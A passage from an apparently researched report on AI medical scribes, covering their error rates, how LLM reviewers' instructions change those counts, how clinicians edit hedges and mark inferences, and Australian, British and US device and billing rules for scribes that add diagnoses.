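The splint was a thumb spica, which holds the thumb and wrist still. The doctor proposed it, then said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied". All 11 findings come from this one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, one each by Scribes A and B, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. They do show that a scribe can produce a false record using only words that someone spoke.

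People who disagree about inference would still agree on most of these errors. An invented allergy or a splint the doctor had ruled out would be an error even under Augnito's lenient rules.

### The diagnosis that went missing

Scribe A also made the opposite mistake, leaving out diagnoses that the doctor had stated aloud. In one consultation the doctor told the patient, "I think your symptoms are suggestive of something called gastroenteritis". The note recorded the advice that followed but no diagnosis, so the next doctor would see a plan without the reason for it. There were 53 such findings, from 22 consultations, and the refuting models rated 52 of them highly important.

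Scribe A added less than the other two products. It accounted for only 10 of the 93 findings on invented identities and none of those on invented dates or telephone examinations, while missing diagnoses made up 53 of its 128 findings. A scribe doesn't need to infer anything to write down a diagnosis that the doctor has just given, so even the strictest rule against unstated content would have allowed it. Augnito warned that strict reviews would teach scribes to leave out useful reasoning, but these omissions don't seem to come from that kind of caution. Diagnoses were missing in both of Scribe A's note formats, and the researchers attributed this to how the product lays out its notes. Scribe A also worked from text while the others worked from audio, which may explain some of the difference in what they added.

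### What the patient's file would have changed

Many clinics connect their scribe to the patient's file, which would supply the name and sex. The scribe would also have the date of the visit. The researchers therefore recalculated their headline figure, the share of notes with at least one finding. It falls from 31.3% to 27.3% without the invented identities, and to 24.8% without the invented dates as well. Together, these exclusions remove only 37 of the 177 affected notes, because the rest had something else wrong with them.

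The 24.8% is based on the assumption that the file would prevent every error of these two types and no others, so it is not an estimate of how a connected scribe would perform. A medication list might also have prevented some of the 111 findings on allergies and drugs, the largest group. In one note, ibuprofen taken for menstrual cramps became nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. In another, the skin moisturiser Cetraben became the antihistamine cetirizine. A file wouldn't have helped when a doctor newly prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day and the note gave half that dose.

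Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes getting the names of medicines and illnesses wrong in ordinary use too. A patient's file can also introduce errors. The London man invited to diabetic eye screening had a false diagnosis in his file, and a scribe that relied on it would have repeated the mistake. *One note in three* did not test what the products do when the file and the conversation disagree.

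### The same complaints under two instructions

The researchers then tested how much their count depended on their own rules. They took 115 of the notes, about a fifth, with the 1,295 possible errors that had passed the importance filter. Claude Opus 5 had already judged these possible errors under an instruction to refute them. It now judged them again with the same notes, transcripts and settings, but was told to act like an informal reviewer just before the note is signed. It was to keep any complaint that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even a minor or arguable one.

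| | Told to refute | Told to review before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints upheld | 121 of 1,295 (9.3%) | 1,023 of 1,295 (79.0%) |
| Notes with at least one upheld complaint | 27.8% | 96.5% |

*One note in three* calls the first instruction strict and the second lenient, but "strict" has the opposite effect here from the one it had in Augnito's experiment. The strict reviewer here requires more before it accepts a complaint about a note, so it counts fewer errors, whereas Augnito's strict judge held the notes themselves to a higher standard and counted more. The new experiment is better controlled than Augnito's, because only the instruction changed.

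A company could honestly report that 28% of its notes contain an error, and a critic could honestly report 97% for the same notes. Neither figure is the true error rate, and neither means much without saying what the reviewers had to count. The rate also depends on the reviewer. With the same instruction to refute, GPT-5.5 found errors in 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5. Using both models, with a third to settle disagreements, made little difference and upheld 10.3% of the complaints.

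The experiment does not isolate the effect of accepting inferences, because the original instruction excuses trivial errors as well as justified inferences, and favours the note in cases of doubt. Some of the biggest changes had little to do with inference. For example, 4.3% of complaints about text in the wrong section survived under the original procedure, compared with 88.5% under the new instruction.

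The instruction to refute also changes which errors appear common. In the full study, 32.2% of complaints about doses and measurements survived, and 24.6% of those about fabricated content, because a reviewer can settle these by looking at the transcript. Only 6.1% of complaints about omissions survived, and 4.5% of those about plans or possibilities that the note presented as done or definite, because these call for more judgement. A hospital that compared scribes in this way could favour one that leaves too much out.

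### Human checks and missing comparisons

Two doctors checked samples of the findings without knowing which had survived. One, who had designed the method and helped write the paper, agreed with 20 of 21 surviving findings. The other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12 she saw. Between them they covered 33 of the 618.

The doctors also saw 13 complaints that the models had rated as important but rejected, and they considered all 13 to be real errors. One note recorded a doctor's general warning about meningitis, which described a rash that doesn't fade when pressed, as a finding about the patient, whose rash did fade. These answers suggest that 31.3% is too low. But the two doctors accepted 45 of the 46 complaints they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree. Separately, the doctor who had helped write the paper looked at ten omissions that the models had rejected, gave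 a verdict on eight, and agreed with the models on all eight.

The notes came from recorded or simulated consultations, and real ones are longer and messier. The result also depends on the mix of material. At least one finding survived in 43.4% of notes from the British recordings, but in only 13.5% of notes from ten scenarios whose writer did not know about the planted details. Claude Opus 5 also discarded 7,780 possible errors as unimportant before anyone else saw them, and nobody checked those decisions.

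The researchers refuse to rank the three products. Findings survived in 21.3% of Scribe A's notes, 40.4% of Scribe B's and 42.3% of Scribe C's, but the products didn't receive the consultations in the same way. If invented identities and dates are excluded, Scribe B does slightly worse than Scribe C. When the reviewer applied the pre-signing instruction, the difference between products in the share of complaints upheld shrank from about 4.5-fold to 1.2-fold.

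The study also has no notes written by doctors for comparison. Doctors' notes contain errors too. The companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, reports at least one material discrepancy in each of the 98 clinician-written notes it audited, although it counted errors differently. *One note in three* cites a scribe company's own comparison, in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI's notes and 20% of the doctors'.

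Human notes had a clearer advantage in a Veterans Health Administration comparison described by UW Medicine (2026). According to HealthDay, raters who didn't know who had written each note scored the human notes higher in all five test cases. In a back pain case, the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. The AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

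### Why other studies report different rates

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of AI medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for reported hallucination rates. The lowest figure matches the one in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who worked for the scribe company Tortus. They tried 18 set-ups, mostly using GPT-4 to write notes from the British recordings also used in *One note in three*. At least two doctors compared each of the 450 notes with its transcript, sentence by sentence. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and judged that the notes had wrongly left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

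These rates are shares of sentences, so they can't be compared directly with the 31.3%. The 191 hallucinated sentences would affect 42% of the notes if each were in a different note, and a much smaller share if they were concentrated in a few. Omissions averaged nearly four sentences per note, but the doctors thought that only 16.7% of them could affect diagnosis or treatment, compared with 44% of the hallucinations.

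The two studies also treat inference differently. Asgari and colleagues counted any sentence without evidence in the transcript as a hallucination, and had a category for causes the model suggested without explicit support. The refuting models in *One note in three* could have accepted some of these as justified inferences. But in many of their prompts, Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 to add nothing that the transcript didn't mention and to write "NOT MENTIONED" where it had nothing to record, which may have reduced the number of fabrications.

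Telling a model to leave blanks doesn't necessarily make it omit more. Asgari and colleagues revised one prompt in several ways, including by adding an option to mark a problem's status as "unknown". Across 25 notes, serious hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and serious omissions from 24 to 10. With so few notes and so many changes at once, the results can't show how much the new option contributed.

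*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) found a much higher error rate when it tested two commercial scribes on scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. Trainee doctors read the doctor's part aloud, then checked the draft notes and found 127 errors across 31 of the 44 notes (70%). Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, compared with 23.1% of the findings in *One note in three*.

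The trainees had just spoken the words, so they could easily notice when a note failed to say which ear the doctor had examined. The refuting models in *One note in three* had to reject a complaint about an omission if they could defend the note at all. In a sample of 40 rejected complaints, a quarter were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. But a doctor who looked for an allergy in the allergy section might still consider it missing.

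Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied real visits at the University of California, Davis. Doctors judged 356 AI drafts of notes on their own patients, usually on the day of the visit. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%, and rated 5.3% as containing an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. About 32% had at least one problem, which is a different measure from the similar 31.3% in *One note in three*. The doctors were volunteers who relied on memory, and they counted a draft as having an omission if it lacked anything they would have included.

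They also knew what they had thought and done during the visit, even if they hadn't said it aloud. A doctor can recognise an unstated diagnosis as their own, or know that it is wrong, while a reviewer with only the transcript can just judge whether it is plausible. One draft that Taylor and colleagues describe wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and the doctor rated the potential harm at 4 out of 5. If the conversation had included metformin and blood sugar, a reviewer with only the transcript might have accepted the diagnosis as a reasonable inference.

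## Marking inferences in clinical drafts, and what clinicians do with them

A doctor can quickly confirm or delete "diabetes" in a draft, but only after noticing that the software inferred it. The most familiar way to mark an inference is a hedge, such as "likely" or "possibly". Hedges are easy to count, and a research group at the University of California, Irvine, has compared the hedges in AI drafts with those in the notes clinicians signed.

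### Hedges before and after signing

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied two commercial scribes in outpatient clinics. The scribes could draft four sections of a note: the history, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The researchers analysed the draft and signed versions of 62,811 sections.

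The researchers matched each sentence in a draft with the most similar sentence in the signed section. If the two were close but not identical, they counted the sentence as rewritten and searched the changed words for 536 hedging terms from two existing lists. Three of the researchers had labelled 386 of the terms as making a statement less certain ("likely", "maybe"), 46 as making it more certain ("definitely") and 104 as neutral.

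Clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381 in the passages they rewrote. Of the 6,568 sections where these changes involved terms that affect certainty, 52% became less certain, 38% became more certain, and in the rest the changes cancelled out. Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to make drafts less certain.

But the rewritten passages also grew by 43%, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, while the number of hedges rose by 49%. The passages had about 29 hedges per thousand words before the edits and 30 after them, and the sentences that clinicians added from scratch had about 31. Most of the extra hedges came with the extra text. The list of hedges also includes "or" and "if", so when a doctor adds "call us if the fever returns", it counts as a hedge even though it expresses no doubt.

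Individual substitutions are better evidence. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times, more than they made any other substitution, and to "possible" another 20 times. In these cases the software had expressed some uncertainty, but less than the clinician wanted. Neither of the reverse changes is among the ten most common, so each happened at most 19 times. Still, 91 substitutions are few in 62,811 sections.

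The study can't show where in the note clinicians wanted more doubt, because it doesn't separate the assessment from the history. It also doesn't count hedges in the 216,199 draft sentences that clinicians deleted, so deleting an overconfident diagnosis would not register as a change in certainty. Dermatologists moved furthest towards uncertainty, while urologists and endocrinologists moved towards certainty, so a single default level of hedging would suit some clinicians better than others.

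### What clinicians say they want

The same group interviewed 30 clinicians who used Abridge's scribe. A common complaint in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) was that drafts stated possibilities as facts. When one clinician said "possibly", the draft would present the diagnosis as definite. Another had to say aloud that tests were meant to confirm a diagnosis, or the draft would record it as already confirmed.

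A specialist who prescribes certain drugs for an overactive bladder complained that drafts made the treatment look inappropriate, apparently because the software had linked the drugs to recurrent urinary infections instead. The same error could occur with a patient who takes metformin for something other than diabetes.

Several clinicians wanted cautious wording by default. One expected to make fewer corrections if the drafts contained more hedges, and another wanted the wording to be as strong as the evidence. Some of their reasons were legal. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently. A later reader therefore can't tell whether a hedge in a signed note reflects doubt about the patient, caution about liability, or both.

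Others wanted drafts to go further beyond what was said. A psychiatry clinician called the drafted assessments "severely lacking", because the work involves "reading between the lines" to understand what patients mean. But another clinician wanted the software to record what the clinician says, not "its own version".

These interviews explain the edits well, but they can't show how common each view is. Most of the 30 interviewees were frequent users, and two were co-authors of the study. The interviewers also showed them examples of edits, including changes in certainty, and this may have prompted some of the complaints.

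### Removing inferences and adding reasons

Guo and colleagues report that in their earlier analysis, *From conversation to chart*, clinicians edited most drafts before signing, with the heaviest changes in the assessment and plan. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 713 edits from 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Only 29 edits (4.1%) changed how certain a statement was. They coded 185 edits (25.9%) as changes to a diagnosis, but many of these made a correct diagnosis more specific.

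Some of the edits clearly withdrew a conclusion. Clinicians changed "due to" to "likely due to". One draft gave a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles, and the clinician changed it to a suspected drug rash after a negative blood test. However, the researchers had the two versions of the text but no recording, so they couldn't tell whether the software had inferred the original statement, misheard it, or recorded it correctly before the clinician learned more. Their figures therefore don't show how many edits removed an unwanted inference.

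Clinicians also removed wording that showed where a claim came from. They cut or rewrote clauses such as "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition", sometimes replacing them with a fact such as the patient's current dose of thyroid medication. The original clause marked the explanation as the patient's own. A clinician who wants a concise note may see such wording as padding.

*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of how often clinicians add things the software couldn't have known. The study used 30,000 visits recorded with a commercial scribe. Most of the researchers worked for Abridge, two of them as interns. A language model compared the draft and signed versions of each assessment and plan, and flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one edit that the scribe's input didn't support. One of the researchers checked 20 cases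 and agreed with the model on 80% of them, which lowers the estimate to 45.6%.

With only 20 cases checked, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a little over half. It could also be higher, because the calculation ignores unsupported edits the model missed. Jeong and colleagues point out that unsupported edits aren't necessarily wrong. A doctor may have seen a new laboratory result, examined the patient in silence or spoken to a colleague after the recording ended. The estimate includes all of these as well as unspoken reasoning, so we can't tell how often reasoning alone was missing.

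An Australian hospital trial shows what the missing reasoning can look like. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) describes giving a scribe to 100 outpatient clinicians on the Gold Coast for 16 weeks. It includes part of a draft plan for a patient who had had *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on. The draft recommended another stool test before surgery and told the patient to avoid antibiotics unless absolutely necessary.

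The doctor kept both instructions but added the reasons for the test: "slight ambiguity about the symptoms", the need for surgery and the patient's anxiety. The doctor also added a daily antibiotic to continue until the operation, and the conditions for stopping it. Another doctor in the trial explained, "I don't necessarily say everything." Software might have guessed that the test was a precaution before surgery, but it could hardly have known that the doctor found the symptoms slightly ambiguous unless the doctor had said so.

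In the same trial, a doctor complained that the tool "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". Of the 43 clinicians who answered the survey, 47% had seen hallucinations, and a fifth of those saw them frequently. Memon and colleagues also report that the tool tended towards particular diagnoses and their typical features. Even so, 88% of respondents thought the notes were of good quality. Clinicians evidently want reasoning in their notes, as long as it is their own. The doctor who complained could recognise a conclusion the tool had added, but anyone who read it in a signed note would attribute it to that doctor.

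### What becomes of a mark after signing

A mark has to make clear to the signer what to check, and to later readers what the signer left uncertain. The table shows five kinds of marking, using the example of the patient on metformin.

| Mark | What the signer sees | What survives into the signed note | What the later reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "Presumably diabetes" | The hedge, unless the signer edits it | Doubt, without knowing whose it is |
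| Label | "Diabetes (inferred)" | A label in the text can survive; a highlight on the screen may not | The origin of the statement, or plain "diabetes" if the label has gone |
| Link to the transcript | "Diabetes", with a link to the talk of metformin and HbA1c | The word; the link only if the system keeps both it and the transcript | Usually plain "diabetes" |
| Question | "What is the metformin for?" | The doctor's answer | A statement that the doctor supplied |
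| Coded field | "Diabetes", with its status set to "provisional" | The code, if the record system stores it | The status, if the screen displays it |

Hedges survive copying best because they are part of the sentence. But "possibly diabetes" can mean either that the doctor is unsure of the diagnosis or that the software's inference about the doctor's opinion is uncertain. Later readers need to know about the first kind of uncertainty, but the doctor can resolve the second and should do so before signing. If the doctor knows that the patient has diabetes but leaves "possibly" in the note, the record is less accurate than it could have been.

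**Labels** avoid this ambiguity because "inferred" describes where a statement came from, not how likely it is. But once the doctor confirms the diagnosis, the label is out of date. If it stays, a later reader may distrust a statement the doctor has checked. If the software removes every label at signing, readers can't tell which inferences the doctor confirmed and which the doctor overlooked.

**Links** let the signer check a statement against the conversation. An inference can link only to its evidence, because no sentence in the transcript states the claim. A doctor who clicks on "diabetes" and finds a discussion of metformin might take this as confirmation, so the software would need to distinguish "stated here" from "inferred from this". When the software finds nothing to link to, as with the endoscopy that nobody mentioned in Augnito's stomach-pain consultation, the missing link is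 a useful warning.

Later readers will often get no benefit from links. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that users usually have to copy and paste the text into the patient's file. Products also differ in how long they keep recordings and transcripts. O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate, which protects privacy but also removes what the links point to.

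**Questions** leave the clearest record, because the doctor's answer replaces an inference with a statement. Some police-report software puts the question in the text itself, as a bracketed blank. Some clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues said they already give such answers unprompted, by saying aloud which arm a patient is pointing to or summing up the plan for each problem at the end of the visit. The software then has less to infer. The researchers warn that this habit could make the conversation harder for patients to follow, especially if the doctor uses more medical jargon.

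**Coded fields** can record how certain a doctor is separately from where a statement came from. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has codes for provisional, unconfirmed and confirmed diagnoses, and a separate type of entry for how data came about. Researchers who search records for people with diabetes could then exclude provisional diagnoses. But a code helps a doctor only if the screen displays it, and it may be lost when someone copies the text into a letter.

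### Patients as readers

Patients may also read the notes later, and many can now do so online. Zhou and colleagues cite research suggesting that patients may see unexplained uncertainty as indecision or poor care, whereas a clear and sympathetic explanation can strengthen their trust. An accurate "possibly" could therefore worry a patient if the note doesn't explain it. The note could instead read "Possibly an ulcer; the breath test will help us find out", so that the patient sees both the doubt and the next step.

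The patient surveys are mainly about the use of scribes, and much less about what should go into the note. O'Kane and colleagues describe a survey of 1,893 patients, taken before a scribe was introduced, in which 48% were favourable, 33% neutral and 19% unfavourable. In other research they cite, 81.6% of patients consented after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% after a fuller one that covered data storage and the involvement of companies. Patients' support depended on accuracy and privacy, which gives some reason to think they would object to unmarked guesses.

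Some patients also said they would censor themselves while a scribe was listening. That would leave more unsaid and give the software less evidence for its inferences. In the Gold Coast trial, 59% of 22 patients thought the scribe had a positive effect on their visit, but the questions were about the doctor's attention, not the note.

### Do signers notice?

*One note in three* describes the clinician's signature as the usual reassurance about scribes. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents, 13 of them specifically about AI scribes or AI-written notes, and found that the guidance on scribes also treats the clinician's check as the central safeguard. Atiku argues that the documents do not define a reasonable check, and recommends that future guidance define one and give clinicians protected time for it.

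Human review can work. O'Kane and colleagues report that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But transcription mistakes are often conspicuous. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). The cardiologists also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which appeared after a patient had described their cancer history. In a cardiologist's note, an unwarranted heart diagnosis would be much easier to miss than advice about chemotherapy.

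Errors that look plausible are more likely to survive. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors each worked from that draft. Five removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in. One error can't give a rate, but it shows that the same draft can produce a true or a false record depending on who signs it.

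*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a larger experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

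Rating an image is a different task from checking a note, and according to the review, the studies it found had not directly tested whether fluent text has the same effect. But the radiologists knew that each suggestion came from a machine, so each was in effect labeled, and many radiologists followed the suggestions anyway. A label that reads "inferred" may not protect a signer who has come to trust the software. A question such as "What is the metformin for?" at least doesn't suggest an answer.

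Doctors reviewing drafts of their own visits can rely on memory, though it fades. One doctor in the Gold Coast trial found a passage in a draft and didn't know whether what it described had happened. The doctor admitted to "just trusting what it wrote down" when unable to recall the whole consultation, and said that checking could take as long as writing the note. Another worried that "busy doctors don't check things" once they get used to the software.

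We can't judge how carefully clinicians read a note by how much they edit it. In Harvey et al. (2026), clinicians reported that 84% of notes needed changes to less than a quarter of their content. A lightly edited note may have been accurate, or the clinician may have skimmed it before signing.

Links can reduce the work of checking, but perhaps not enough. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about rare diseases and links its claims to published research. It estimates that a typical AI answer contains 28 clinical claims, which would take about 70 minutes to check by hand. The tool is estimated to cut this by 50–64%, to between 25 and 35 minutes, which is still longer than the 15-minute consultation the paper assumes. Checking a claim against a transcript should be much quicker than searching the medical literature, but few doctors are likely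 to open 28 links for every patient.

### How many marks are too many?

People may stop noticing marks if there are too many. How serious this problem is depends on what the software marks. If it marked everything Augnito's strict judge rejected, it would mark a third of all claims, often for a harmless change of wording. A signer who checked ten marks and found nothing wrong would have good reason to ignore the rest.

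Marks based on the lenient judge's verdicts would be far fewer, but they would miss an inferred diagnosis that was plausible and wrong.

Another method is to mark the places where several AI systems disagree. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* proposes this for medical transcription, where it doesn't require a correct transcript for comparison. The method would probably work less well for finished notes. O'Kane and colleagues report that when different scribes processed the same visit, only 35.8% of their statements were consistent, so it could mark most of the note. It would also miss any inference that all the systems made, and they would probably all infer "diabetes" from a discussion of metformin.

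Abridge's scales of support and harm suggest a better way to choose which inferences to mark. An inferred diagnosis, drug, dose, allergy or plan needs a mark even if it is probably right, because a later doctor may act on it, but a brand name changed to a generic one does not. The software could ask the signer about the few most important inferences before the note is final, while the signer still remembers the visit. It would then ask one question about the patient on metformin, and "likely" and "possibly" could be kept for the doctor's own doubts.

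Selective marking may lead signers to assume that everything without a mark is safe. They would then be less likely to spot errors the software failed to mark or details the note left out. Hospitals could measure this by planting known errors in test drafts, some marked and some not, and counting how many of each the signers correct.

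## Device law and billing rules for scribes that add a diagnosis

A company whose scribe writes "diabetes" when nobody said it may be selling a medical device. In Australia and Britain, that depends largely on whether the software only writes down what people said or adds clinical content. In the United States, adding the diagnosis can also raise what an insurer pays.

### The Australian test

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) says on an undated web page that a scribe is not a medical device if it only turns conversations into written records, without adding clinical content or suggestions that the health professional did not explicitly state. It is likely to be a device if it suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations, or "generates clinical conclusions or assessments". Companies must enter a device on a national register before supplying it in Australia, unless it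 is exempt.

Of the TGA's eight examples, the one about billing codes is closest to the metformin note. The scribe in that example may suggest the code for a condition that someone named, for the doctor to confirm. It stays outside device law because it does not "deduce diagnoses or codes from any implicit information". Talk of metformin and HbA1c is implicit information about diabetes, so a scribe designed to turn it into a diagnosis would fail this test. Abridge grades this inference as reasonable, but the TGA makes no exception for inferences that are probably right. Augnito's product would also fail if it was meant to write notes like the stomach-pain one, which added an assessment and a possible endoscopy.

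The patient's file only partly solves the problem. The TGA lets a scribe copy existing information from the file into a draft letter, but the software must not decide what is relevant. Picking diabetes from a long list of conditions as the reason for the metformin looks like such a decision. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, report that Abridge's scribe does draw on earlier notes and existing diagnoses at the American health network they studied.

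The TGA decides whether a scribe is a medical device by what it is for, judging this from the company's claims and from how a reasonable user would use the product. A scribe that adds a stray "diabetes" to one note would not become a device on that basis alone. A scribe with an "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses is a device even if the company denies it in a disclaimer. A scribe that only summarises also becomes a device if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis, even though the software is the same.

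Some scribes that make recommendations can qualify for an exemption from registration. They must leave the judgement to the clinician, must not analyse information from another medical device, and must show how they arrived at the recommendation. An unexplained "diabetes" in the middle of a note would not meet the last condition, so a company that wanted the exemption would have to mark the scribe's inferences. Its other choices are to remove the feature, withdraw the product or apply for registration. The exemption may have changed. *TGA Regulation and AI Scribes* (Lee, 2026), an article on a scribe company's website, says amendments affecting it take effect on 1 November 2026.

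Enforcement is recent. *‘Little oversight’: Officials air AI scribe worries* (Attwooll, 9 July 2026) reported on government papers that acknowledged unease about the lack of oversight. In *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (The Medical Republic, 2026), a TGA official said that, after a 12-month review, the regulator was moving against companies whose scribes worked as medical devices without approval.

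### Britain since July 2026

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), makes almost the same distinction. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026, includes the same example about codes and implicit information. It classes scribes that suggest diagnoses as devices, but not those that only transcribe, summarise or draft letters for a clinician to review. If a clinician is meant to rely on the software's estimate that a patient has a disease, the product may fall into class IIa, which requires certification by an outside body.

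NHS England, which runs England's health service, adopted this position the same day. According to York (2026), a regulatory consultant, this reversed the much broader view of what counts as a device in its April 2025 guidance.

Under the MHRA's guidance, unintended outputs, including hallucinations, do not in themselves give a scribe a new purpose, although manufacturers are expected to design against them. A company that displays "Suggested diagnosis: diabetes" is therefore selling a device, while one whose summaries sometimes contain an unmarked "diabetes" can argue that the word was an error, even though the doctor is less likely to notice it. That argument would be weaker if the product did this routinely, because the MHRA also considers what a reasonable user would expect from the design.

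On 31 August 2026, Stanciuc reported that the English health service was using 27 scribes, none of which was classed as a medical device. The figures accompanied findings from Healthwatch England, which began its research after patients complained of errors in their records, according to Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026).

One patient read in a scribe's text that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, because the scribe had dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination". Another scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Under the MHRA's guidance, neither the omission nor the fabrication would by itself make the product a device. Because the guidance classifies products by purpose, it can leave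 out some whose mistakes are as dangerous as a wrong inference.

The main safeguard for these products is again the person who signs the record. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, states that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for care. It also tells hospital boards to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed, partly because doctors have no training in judging the accuracy of such products.

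The British position may change again. The independent Health Services Safety Investigations Body began investigating hospital scribes on 6 August 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026). On 10 September, a national commission published recommendations for future rules on AI in healthcare.

### The American alternative: show the reasons

In the United States, software can suggest a diagnosis without counting as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act (2016) excluded some decision-support software from the definition, and FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains which software is excluded. One condition, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let the clinician "independently review the basis" for a recommendation,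 so that the clinician does not rely primarily on it.

A scribe that linked "diabetes" to the discussion of metformin and HbA1c would more plausibly meet this condition than one that wrote only the word. A company might also argue that a word in a draft note is not a recommendation, in which case this part of the law would not help decide the matter.

The January guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version towards software that offers only one answer. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software where only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the agency does not define. The metformin note fits this exception poorly, because diabetes is not the only possible reason to prescribe the drug.

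### How a diagnosis raises a payment

Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, describe how American healthcare payments depend on what clinicians document. When an insurer pays per visit, a doctor who documents a more complex visit can bill at a higher level. Hospitals can receive more for a stay if the record lists diagnoses besides the main one.

Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover people who are entitled to Medicare, the public scheme mainly for those over 65, and the government pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member. The sum is higher for members with more serious diagnoses, so it rises for diabetes but not for prediabetes. The doctor gains only if their contract with the insurer includes a share of the extra money.

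The incentive to add diagnoses is older than AI scribes. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that excessive coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. The association has an interest in blaming insurers, but the commission advises Congress and represents neither hospitals nor insurers.

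Coding a condition means entering its standard code on the claim for payment. The code must rest on the clinician's own statement of the diagnosis, so a coder who sees only metformin and HbA1c should not enter diabetes. HCC Buddy's article for coders, *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026), explains that for outpatients, coders also may not enter a diagnosis that the note calls "probable" or "suspected". Coders also look for signs that the clinician dealt with the condition, using the MEAT criteria (monitoring, evaluation, assessment and treatment). Most chronic conditions count only if someone documents them again each year, according to HCC Buddy's *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026).

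A scribe that writes "type 2 diabetes" based only on metformin and a blood test makes an inference that the coder may not make. Once the doctor signs the note, the diagnosis is the doctor's own statement. The metformin and the blood test then also serve as evidence of treatment and monitoring, so an auditor who checks the diagnosis against the rest of the note will find it consistent.

The table compares the four ways of writing the metformin note, assuming that the diagnosis is not in the patient's file and that the scribe produces such text by design.

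| What the scribe does | Australian device test | Can an American clinic code diabetes? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "Type 2 diabetes. Continue metformin" | Probably a device | Yes, once the doctor signs |
| Writes "Continue metformin (presumably diabetes)" | Probably a device, because it still suggests a diagnosis | No, unless the doctor removes the doubt |
| Writes "Continue metformin" | Not a device | No |
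| Asks "What is the metformin for?" | Probably not a device, because it suggests no answer | Yes, if the doctor answers "diabetes" and signs |

A hedged diagnosis therefore costs the clinic money and still leaves the company subject to device law. For the stomach-pain patient, "suspected peptic ulcer" was more accurate, but "peptic ulcer disease" is the wording a clinic can code. Asking the clinician a question works best for both billing and device law. The TGA's page gives some support for this, since it allows scribes to present "reminders or checks for potentially missing data".

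### Billing after scribes arrived

The measured effects of scribes on billing vary widely. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1.2 million outpatient visits at the University of California, San Francisco, between January 2023 and April 2025. They measured billing in relative value units, the points from which Medicare calculates a fee, and compared changes among 698 doctors who adopted a scribe with changes among 867 who did not.

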